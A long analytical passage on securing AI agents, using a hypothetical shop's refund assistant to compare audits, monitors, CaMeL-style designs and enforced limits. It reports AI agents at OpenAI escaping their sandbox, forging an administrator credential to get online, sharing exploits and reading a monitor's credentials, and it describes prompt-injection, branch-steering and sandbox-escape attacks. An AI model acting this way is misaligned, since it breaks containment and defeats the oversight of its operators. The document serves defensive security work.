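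Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. A statement that Anthropic has "external evaluators" could refer to any of these arrangements.

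OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be less willing to show an evaluator where the problems are. METR has proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff in private, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews would stay private.

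Financial ties can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Even an honest Accenture team might know that a damaging report could lose their colleagues a much larger contract.

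Non-profits that fund themselves avoid that conflict, but they are small. METR and Redwood needed three people and six days to study agent activity at one company, mostly from a single week. Doing this continuously at every large developer would take far more staff, and someone independent of the developers would have to pay them.

### When an audit is compulsory

Illinois will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028. Until then, developers can postpone a review, choose a friendlier reviewer or withdraw access after a bad report, limited only by their contracts and the risk of bad publicity.

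Developers cannot refuse an audit that the law requires, but the audit's value as evidence depends on the terms of the law. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still has a reason to keep the client happy. If the law requires the auditor to check only whether the developer followed its own safety policy, a developer with a weak policy can pass.

Auditors could be more useful if they had the right to choose which transcripts to examine, publish a summary without the developer's approval, and attack the system again after it was repaired. The investigators at OpenAI had to negotiate for the transcripts and never got to test the repairs.

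## Designed-in controls and what they guarantee

An auditor who reviews 200 refunds learns only what the assistant did in those cases. A designed-in control can support a claim about every case, because something other than the model enforces the control. That claim depends on assumptions about the rest of the system, and the sandbox around OpenAI's evaluations failed because one of those assumptions was false.

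### Enforced limits, instructions and monitors

The shop could apply its $200 rule in three ways. It could put the rule in the assistant's standing instructions, as it does now. It could have a second model read each refund request and block any that look wrong. Or it could have the payment service reject every refund above $200 that lacks an employee's signed approval.

The instruction works only when the model follows it, and the monitor only when it judges the case correctly. Either can get one email right and the next one wrong, so a fraudster can keep rewording the request. The payment service compares two numbers, so rewording the email doesn't affect it. Its rule can still have gaps. If the shop's engineers forgot about large refunds split into three, the service will pay them all. But a reviewer can find that gap by reading the rule, whereas nobody can inspect a model and list all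 the emails that would fool it.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much rewording helps an attacker. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every attack in a fixed set aimed at an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The researchers then had another model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, telling it only how often each version worked. The success rate rose from zero to 28%.

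Instructions can still make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with OpenAI's production software and system prompt (the standing instructions for a product) instead of the lighter, generic prompts used in research. OpenAI's report attributes the result to ChatGPT's software in one passage and to Codex's in another.

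The report gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. Suppose 10% of runs attempted an attack before the change and 0.1% did afterwards. In 20,000 runs, the operator would have about 20 attempts to deal with instead of 2,000, which would greatly help its security staff. But in July, agents passed their discoveries to hundreds of others, so a few successful attempts could have done much of the same damage. The rate also describes one model on one set of tasks, and a new model or a more frustrating task could raise it again.

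OpenAI's auto-review, in which another model checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run, has a similar limit. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested, but an attacker needs only one that it misses.

### What each control guarantees

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists restricted permissions, sandboxes, human approval and rollback among the ways to control an agent. The table shows how the shop could use these and related controls, with example amounts and time limits.

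| Control | What it guarantees at the shop | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the permissions a job needs) | The assistant can read only orders placed from the sender's email address | The address is genuine, and the assistant can reach no stronger credential | It cannot help a customer who writes from a new address |
| Short-lived credential for each task | A stolen credential stops working after ten minutes | A thief cannot renew it or exchange it for a stronger one | Slow tasks fail partway through |
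| Blocked outbound connections | The assistant's computer can connect only to services on a list | No service on the list passes data to places off it | The assistant cannot check a courier's website until someone adds it |
| Separation of instructions from untrusted text | Nothing in an email can add an action to the assistant's plan | The shop's own instructions are sound, and the software tracks where each value came from | The assistant cannot do a job whose steps appear only in the email |
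| Limits on amounts | The assistant pays out at most $200 per refund and $1,000 a day | Every payment goes through the service that keeps count | Honest customers wait on busy days |
| Human approval | No refund above $200 goes out without an employee's signature | The assistant cannot sign, and the employee sees the whole case | Staff time and slower refunds |
| Reversible operations | The shop can restore any deleted record for 30 days | The assistant cannot delete the copies, and someone notices in time | Storage, and slower removal of data that customers want erased |

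A limit on refund amounts caps the shop's losses, which no test can do. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the assistant can misdirect no more than $30,000 in a 30-day month, whatever fraudsters write. Without the daily limit, the $200 limit on each refund would still allow 100 bad refunds in an afternoon, a loss of $20,000.

Short-lived credentials protect against theft, but a hijacked assistant still holds a valid credential while it works. Their protection also depends on the service that issues them. When OpenAI's agents took over Artifactory in June, they started with the ordinary shared login that let them download packages. OpenAI explains that an agent used this login to obtain a legitimate renewal token, then submitted the token with a forged administrator credential. Artifactory should have rejected the forgery, but an old part of its software returned a genuine administrator credential.

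Limiting outbound connections to an approved list would not by itself keep customers' addresses inside the shop, because the list has to include the mail server and the assistant could still email 100 addresses to a stranger. The shop could make the reply tool send only to the person who wrote in, but that person may be the fraudster. Under least privilege, the assistant can read only the sender's orders and reply only to the sender, so it has no other customer's address to give away, provided its case memory contains none.

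Requiring human approval guarantees only that someone approved the action, not that they considered it carefully. CaMeL's designers, who built it as a defence against prompt injection, warned about "user fatigue", in which people asked to approve too many actions start approving everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests letting read-only actions through after a basic check, asking for quick confirmation of changes within the user's own environment, and keeping the strictest approval for payments and other actions that are hard to undo. Fewer requests would give employees more time to think about each one, but the business would have to rely on its other controls for the actions employees no longer review.

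### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps trusted instructions separate from untrusted text, which ordinary agents mix together. Mixing them has caused flaws in deployed products. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

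At the shop, CaMeL would handle the email about the broken kettle like this:

1. The shop's instruction ("refund the order if the customer reports damage, then reply") goes to a planning model, which never sees the email.
2. The planning model writes a short program. It reads the email, finds the order, checks whether the customer reports damage, refunds the price to the original card if so, and sends a reply.
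3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools.
4. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model has to answer in a fixed form, such as an order number or a yes or no.
5. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the email carries the email's label.
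6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policy, for example that the card number must come from the order database.

The fraudster's hidden instruction to refund $190 to his own card reaches only the quarantined model. That model may give a false answer, but it cannot call the payment service, and the planning model has already written the program. If the false answer ended up in the card number field, its label would show that it came from an email, and the interpreter would block the payment.

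The labels correct a flaw in an earlier design. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed separating the planning model from the quarantined one, but his design didn't track the data that passed between them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes how this could fail. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes changes the address, and the agent follows the right steps but sends the document to the attacker.

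The main guarantee, as stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. A separate guarantee about data is only as good as the policies the operator has written.

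### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

Early descriptions suggested that CaMeL barely reduced agents' task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, say it completed 67% of tasks, a figure they give second-hand.

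Later evaluations of CaMeL found larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw, the rival design the paper proposes, it completed 59. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including one of their own, and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of their five models.

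The clearest comparison of agents with and without CaMeL comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL. They gave 112 industrial tasks to teams of agents running on five models. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models are probably better at writing a complete program in advance, so the loss may keep shrinking. The researchers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output beforehand, because the planning model never sees those outputs.

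The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since almost anything might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and other surprises. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

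Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the steps exist only in text the planning model isn't allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 41 defences, finds that most cannot support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. These are also the tasks on which an agent most needs protection. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17% when the user specified everything.

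I think of this as a choice about what the agent is for.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept that their designs restrict agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The shop could accept this restriction more easily than most operators because complaints about broken goods follow a few predictable patterns, and a member of staff can handle the rest.

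### What CaMeL leaves open

A fraudster who cannot add a refund to the plan can still try to trigger a refund that the plan already includes. For example, he could buy a kettle, receive it in perfect condition, and write an email that makes the quarantined model output "yes" for the question about damage. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, a web advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

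Tallam and Miller point out other gaps in CaMeL. It treats the user's request as safe, so it offers no protection if an attacker has tricked the user into pasting in a harmful one. It can also pass a misleading sentence from a document to a human reader, who might act on it. And an outsider can sometimes learn a secret from the pattern of an agent's actions. For example, if the shop's program contacted a courier's website once for every order a customer had placed, the courier could count the orders without seeing them.

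The separation also does not stop a planning model from overstepping by itself. If that model split a $600 refund into three, no untrusted text would be involved, and only the shop's policies could stop it. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so a rule about the whole job is hard to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. The shop could use it to reject a plan that might refund the same order twice, or might end with neither a refund nor a referral to staff. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It also would not detect three refunds spread over three separate plans.

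A team of agents can be insecure even when each agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the results, and a third agent sent messages. They hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handled the instruction safely as data. But the coordinator included its summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

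The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. In the industrial test, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Zero successes in 949 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4% for each model, so the better reason for confidence is that the software blocks untrusted data from the instruction channel. This closes only that route, and attackers can still use branch steering.

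### The permitted way out of OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's evaluation sandbox was a designed-in control. It gave each run its own container, an isolated space on a shared computer, and many containers had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had agents get software packages through Artifactory partly to reduce outside access and partly to make the work more reliable.

Part of the control worked even during the July incident. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it (a simulated computer that runs on a real one). OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked its attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then got online through Artifactory. Sandboxed agents still could not connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI had needed to ensure that they could not reach it by any route.

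That broader claim depended on Artifactory never forwarding a request it shouldn't. Artifactory is a large program with many functions, and the agents found flaws in it that its maker did not know about. A reviewer could not have been expected to find each flaw, but could have seen from the design alone that sandboxed agents could reach a complicated program with internet access.

OpenAI could have made a stronger claim if staff had copied approved packages to a package server with no internet connection. Agents would then have had to wait whenever they needed a package nobody had copied. Read-only access would also have stopped agents from using their ordinary login to leave messages, although a new flaw might have given them another way to write.

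Designed-in controls may still be better than instructions, but the incident shows that they move the uncertainty from the model's behaviour to the software that enforces the limit and the completeness of the list of routes. The software that enforces the shop's payment limit might be a few lines that an engineer can check in an hour, whereas Artifactory had far too much code for anyone to check completely.

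### When layers fail together

After the incident, OpenAI concluded that operators should not assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Independence greatly reduces the chance that all of them fail. Suppose the shop estimates a 1% chance that a fraudster gets past its card restriction this year and a 1% chance that he gets past a separate daily limit. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000.

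Now suppose the shop keeps both settings on the same server, and one in ten failures of the card restriction comes from a break-in there that also removes the daily limit. The chance that both fail rises to about one in 900. A third limit on the same server would barely help, because the break-in would remove it too. The shop would do better to have its bank enforce the daily limit, using a login stored away from the assistant.

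OpenAI's containers, virtual machines and network rules look like three barriers, but the network rules allowed traffic to Artifactory, so an agent that could exploit Artifactory did not have to defeat them. Agents later read the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, which gave them a possible way to attack detection as well as prevention.

Agents that share discoveries also make layers of defense less independent. A human intruder who finds the flaw in one layer might never find the flaw in the next. With hundreds of agents, one can find the first flaw, another can find the second, and a third can combine them.

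### What OpenAI is building

OpenAI's plan for its research systems assumes that agents will sometimes break into a machine or a supporting service, and is meant to keep them from getting any further. The technical report lists this work under "Changes made", but its wording shows that some of the changes were unfinished on 26 August 2026.

| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI |
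|---|---|
| Remove Artifactory from the sandboxes | Done in July |
| Run sandboxed work inside small virtual machines | Required since 20 July |
| Deny high-risk work any direct or indirect internet route, except a service that supplies stored web pages | Described as in force |
| Enforce network limits separately at the sandbox and across the wider cluster of machines | Described as in force |
| Limit other research systems to an approved list of outside destinations | Under way |
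| Isolate, restrict or replace the shared services agents can still reach | Under way |
| Build automated tools that regularly test the isolation | In development |

The separate network limits address the July failure most directly, because an agent that defeats its sandbox's controls should still face others that it cannot change. OpenAI has not published the details needed to judge how independent the two sets of controls are, such as whether the same staff accounts can alter both.

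The service for stored web pages deserves the closest review because it occupies much the same position as Artifactory did. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research went online through OpenAI's earlier web cache, found exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to set up a small relay program on that site. OpenAI now allows some research to fetch live pages through the service, case by case and under the same security controls. An agent has little opportunity to send data out through a service that returns only stored pages, but if the service fetches live pages, the agent can pass data to an outsider in the web address it requests.

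## Can testing and repair take the place of designed-in controls?

Designed-in controls cost the shop something every day. Honest customers wait for approvals, and the assistant has to turn away people who write from a new address. A manager might reasonably propose skipping most of these controls, testing the assistant hard, launching it, and fixing whatever goes wrong. In its strongest form, the proposal rests on four premises:

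- Testing finds serious failures before they do harm.
- Each repair removes a whole class of failure, including cases the testers never tried.
- The failures that remain are rare, quickly noticed and reversible.
- The system changes slowly enough for test results to stay valid.

If all four held, the shop would get most of the safety of designed-in controls at much lower cost. Most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary software, where engineers have debated the same proposal since the 1970s.

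### What the early penetration studies found

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson (1972) advised that protection had to be designed in from the start, because engineers could not reliably add it to a finished system. He described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data. Programs must not be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. A payment service that only compares two card numbers could come close to this standard, but OpenAI's Artifactory server was far too large to meet it.

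Paul Karger and Roger Schell (1974) attacked Multics, one of the few systems of the time designed with security as a main aim. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, describes ways to break in through the hardware, software and operating procedures. They also showed how someone could hide a trap door, a secret way past the access checks, in the system's code. A tester who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to find the trap door by trial and error.

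Karger and Schell concluded that the Air Force could not open Multics to users without clearances, but could use it in a benign setting where everyone was cleared for at least Secret material. They judged its design significantly better than those of other systems and a good base for a secure successor.

The Multics study is good evidence that testing can find serious failures early, because the Air Force learned of the flaws while it was still deciding how to use the system. But if the attacks had failed, Karger and Schell could not have certified Multics as secure. They used the successful attacks to argue for a better design.

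A defender of testing could reply that this team was small and had limited time. If testers could search a system almost completely, a failed attack would be much stronger evidence that the system is secure.

### Whether flaws run out

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that years of searching had left programs with fewer flaws. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant over long periods. If it does, finding and publishing a flaw may do more harm than good, because the announcement helps attackers, and many users are slow to install patches.

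Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers will find a flaw by themselves, and that they would then break into 1,000 computers. Leaving the flaw alone would lead to 100 break-ins on average. If publishing the repair leads to 200 break-ins on computers whose owners haven't installed it, finding and repairing the flaw has made things worse.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) reached a more encouraging result in *Milk or Wine*. They traced flaws through 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security, over seven and a half years. About 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first. Researchers reported flaws in this old code less often over time, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. If half disappeared every 2.6 years, one in eight would still be there after 7.8 years.

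AI systems have since made searching for bugs much faster. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of those 423. AI agents did the searching, although Firefox itself is ordinary software.

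Mozilla ran many copies of the model at once on temporary machines. It told each copy that a particular file contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case that triggered it. Running the test case separated real bugs from the kind of plausible guess that had made many earlier AI bug reports a burden. Mozilla's staff then removed duplicates, rated the bugs and fixed them. More than 100 people contributed code.

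Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but an attacker could not necessarily use each one to take over a computer. SecurityWeek cautions that such counts can include bugs in code that nobody can exploit. Mozilla usually rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes, without building a full attack. An attacker would normally need several bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence. Even so, experts had missed some of the bugs that AI systems found for 15 or 20 years.

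Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. It had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and Firefox consists of modules that people can reason about. A couple of weeks later, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all the defects.

They still had not reached it in the autumn. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 41 of them reported by OpenAI, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). In early November OpenAI claimed to have found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox 161, released on 24 November, had 110 security fixes, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 161」を試す* (2026).

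These figures can't show whether the number of remaining flaws is shrinking. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug its own staff find, instead of grouping them as it used to, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that advisory counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Search tools also keep improving. In 2025, the methods then available were missing hundreds of flaws, so the steady 20 to 30 fixes a month did not mean that few remained.

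The overlap between independent searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it finds other flaws equally easily, its 80 are also 40% of the total, so the total would be 200. Together the teams have found 140, which leaves 60. But if both teams use similar models, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and this estimate will be too low.

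### Program bugs and an agent's behaviour

Some of this success carries over to agents. The refund assistant's scaffolding, filters and credentials are ordinary software, and an AI system could search them for flaws much as it searched Firefox. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, written after an earlier search found 22 security flaws and 90 other bugs, predicts a "substantial backlog" of such bugs in widely used software. The shop's payment connection may well contain some.

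The model inside the assistant is harder to repair. A Firefox bug lies in particular lines of code, so an engineer can change them and run the test case again. When an email causes the assistant to misdirect a refund, the error arises from billions of numbers in the model, and no engineer can identify which ones are wrong. The developer could train the model to resist similar emails, but that training may change how it responds to other emails.

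Mozilla's argument that defects are finite also depends on people being able to understand the program. Nobody can divide a language model into modules and reason about each one. Mozilla adds in a footnote that even ordinary programs could become too hard for people to understand as AI writes more of their code, and that bugs might then grow more complex faster than people's ability to find them improves.

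Automated searching also needs a clear sign of failure. Mozilla had software that recognises certain memory errors, and the shop could check that each refund went to the card used for the purchase. But no program can reliably tell from an email whether a kettle arrived broken. If the assistant refunds $150 for an undamaged kettle, a tester may have no clear sign of the mistake, such as a crash, to look for.

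Testing can be enough for failures the shop can tolerate. The best argument for relying on it with agents is that the shop needs only a low enough failure rate, not a complete list of bad emails, and automated attackers can supply thousands of examples for training and filtering. But some attacks may still work after the rate falls, and a fraudster can keep looking for them.

### Repairs that remove a class of failure

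In *Testing for Security During Development* (1998), Gary McGraw urged engineers to abandon "penetrate and patch", the habit of releasing software and repairing flaws as they emerge. Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and attackers may keep the flaws they find secret. Hurried patches can introduce new flaws or fix a symptom but not its cause. Busy administrators leave patches uninstalled. The shop avoids this last problem because it runs a single copy of its assistant, but the others still apply.

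A repair can remove a class of failure, as one of Mozilla's did in Firefox. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default in the browser's most privileged process instead of fixing each escape route separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI bug search, they saw many attempts at this kind of attack, and the frozen prototypes had stopped them.

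That is strong evidence that one repair can block attacks nobody has tried yet. But freezing the templates is a designed-in control, and it removed a class of failure by taking away something the attacks depended on.

The shop would face the same choice after a fraudster used white text to redirect $190. It could block white text, but the fraudster could then switch to pale grey. It could ask its supplier for a model that resists hidden instructions better, which would make many such attacks succeed less often. Or it could restrict the payment credential to the original card, so that no wording could redirect the money. If the shop restricts the credential, its repair will be the designed-in control that the manager wanted to skip.

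OpenAI responded to its own incident in a similar way. Agents in its internal evaluations got around the July repair in under two days. In August the company was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A repair can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive the finished update, and an attacker can work backwards from the change to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that in experiments by the research organisation Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version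 came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and other experiments.

The published repairs were not enough for the model to attack the most recent versions of Firefox successfully. It also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome would resist a better attempt.

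These results change Rescorla's calculation in both directions. If attackers have the same AI tools as defenders, they are more likely to find a flaw independently, so defenders have more reason to find it first. But attackers can also turn a published repair into an attack sooner. According to Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla plans to release some repairs for different layers of defence at different times, so that an attacker gets fewer clues at once. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues point out that their own attacks took less than two days.

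### Drafting replies and paying out money

Whether the remaining failures are tolerable depends heavily on what the assistant does. The shop might use it to draft replies and suggest refunds, with an employee checking each draft, sending it and making any payment. Or it might let the assistant send replies and pay refunds unattended.

| | Drafting for approval | Paying out unattended |
|---|---|---|
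| Stopping a bad action | An employee can delete the draft | Only an enforced limit or a working monitor can stop it |
| Undoing it | Costs nothing before sending | The bank may recover a payment, but nobody can recover a leaked address |
| Noticing it | The employee reads the draft, with varying care | Someone has to check the logs, or a customer has to complain |
| What tests have to show | Employees catch most bad drafts | Serious failures stay rare when fraudsters keep trying |

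Suppose the shop receives 400 emails a day and the assistant makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000. Without review, a mistake would reach a customer about every two and a half days. If employees review the drafts and miss one bad draft in 20, and their errors are unrelated to the assistant's, a mistake would reach a customer about every 50 days. The real benefit could be smaller, because a fraudster might fool both the assistant and the employee with the same story.

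The shop can rely much more on testing and repair when the assistant only writes drafts. It can correct a clumsy apology before sending it and learn from the correction. But this relies on a designed-in control, because the assistant has no permission to send messages or move money.

The shop should judge each of the unattended assistant's actions separately. It could accept an occasional unwarranted $40 refund, provided the payment service enforces a daily limit, and use complaints and spot checks to make such refunds rarer. But the assistant should not be able to read other customers' records at all, because a leak of their addresses could go unnoticed and the shop couldn't reverse it. A hospital or a bank would have more actions that can cause unnoticed, irreversible harm, and less room to learn from mistakes.

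### Keeping test results up to date

The old code in OpenBSD became safer partly because nobody changed it. An agent rarely goes unchanged for that long. The shop's supplier replaces the model, staff reword the standing instructions, and the case memory grows with every customer. The shop can delay some of these changes by keeping a fixed version of the model, but attackers will keep improving. A browser version that was hard to attack in early September might become easy once a cheap model can carry out the attack.

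*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls for continuous testing because red-teaming is "often episodic". A team may find a weakness once, and nobody tests the next version as hard. The paper proposes that experts write attacks, scoring guidelines and audit rules in advance, so that software can apply them repeatedly. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the tool that does this.

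The shop could apply continuous red-teaming to its refund rule in five steps:

1. It states a security property precisely: no refund goes to a card other than the one used for the purchase.
2. It writes a check that doesn't depend on the assistant's account of events. A program compares the sandbox payment log with the order records.
3. It saves every attack that has ever worked and runs the whole collection, with reworded versions, whenever the model, instructions, tools or permissions change.
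4. It adds new attacks on a regular schedule, from automated attackers and from people who have not seen the old ones.
5. It blocks the new version if the property fails, and suspends live refunds if the same weakness exists there.

Bousetouane tried the method on test agents for finance, healthcare and programming, over 23,500 turns of conversation. Some agents claimed to have recorded information without calling the tool that would record it. Others skipped required compliance checks without saying so. A program can find both failures by checking the record of tool calls. These findings are more dependable than other models' scores for the quality of the agents' behaviour.

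The saved attacks are best at catching old weaknesses that return, and only new attacks provide evidence about what the shop has not yet considered. Mozilla similarly plans to have AI systems scan each change to Firefox's code as developers add it.

### Why a design still has to be attacked

Testing cannot replace designed-in controls, but it is still needed to check them. Multics had a strong security design, yet Karger and Schell broke the security of the version in use. They exploited flaws in how the system was built and run, including faulty hardware, coding mistakes and careless procedures.

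Firefox, for example, uses RLBox to confine code written by outsiders, and software checks each value that passes from the confined code to the trusted part of the browser. An AI system recently found a gap in this check and used it to escape. The boundary was in the right place, but the program that enforced it had a mistake. CaMeL's interpreter and the shop's payment service could contain similar mistakes.

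Careful review can expose some false assumptions without an attack, and a mathematical proof can rule out whole categories of error. But a proof applies to a model of the system. If the proof assumes that every payment goes through one service, but an engineer has left an old payment route open for emergencies, the shop is exposed even though the proof is correct. An attacker in the sandbox might find the old route because they don't have to make the same assumption.

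The most useful attacks on a control assume that the other defences have failed. When Mozilla searched for sandbox escapes, it let the AI system rewrite the Firefox code that ran inside the sandbox. This tested whether the sandbox could contain an attacker who already controlled that part of the browser.

The shop could test its payment service the same way by replacing the language model with a short program that requests the most damaging refunds it can. The program would try other people's cards, negative amounts, repeated order numbers, three refunds of $200, and two simultaneous requests. If the payment service accepts any of these, the shop has found a fault in the control, even if no email has ever led the assistant to try it.

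These attacks still cover only a sample of possible requests, so engineers should combine them with a review of the service's rules. The shop should also run the attacks after routine changes to the service, since an engineer could accidentally disable a card check while fixing something else.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

The shop now needs a way to judge whether its controls, tests and monitoring are enough together. It could write a safety case, a type of structured argument that safety-critical industries used long before AI developers took an interest, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

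The shop might begin with the claim that the unattended assistant will not lose more than $1,000 a day through refunds or reveal one customer's address to another. It would then divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service enforces the daily limit | Code review, and attacks by a program that replaces the model | Another route to the money |
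| The assistant can read only the sender's records | Review of database permissions, and attempts to read other records | A stronger credential the assistant can find, or a forged sender address |
| Case memory contains no other customer's address | Tests of the software that separates each customer's notes | A note saved under the wrong customer |
| Staff will notice and stop a failure within an hour | Drills in which managers plant failures without warning | Too many false alarms, or nobody on duty at the weekend |
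| The evidence still describes the running system | Automatic tests after every change | A change that does not trigger the tests |

Each kind of evidence covers a weakness in another. Code review supports a claim about all refunds, testers use attacks to look for mistakes in the review, and monitoring may catch what both missed. The column of possible objections matters as much as the evidence because an outside reviewer can use it to decide where to look. If the shop discovers an emergency payment route, it knows which claim has failed and that it must suspend refunds or close the route.

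*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* supports this kind of combination. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, resistance to attack, assurance while the agent runs, and the ability to interrupt it. They note that the evidence and tools are much more mature for some principles than for others, and that multi-agent systems are among the least settled areas.

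A safety case can look more certain than it is. Suppose the shop needs all five claims to be true and is 95% confident in each. If errors in the claims are independent, it should be only about 77% confident in the whole argument. The shop may also have written the case to justify a launch date, and people who want a particular answer tend to notice the evidence for it.

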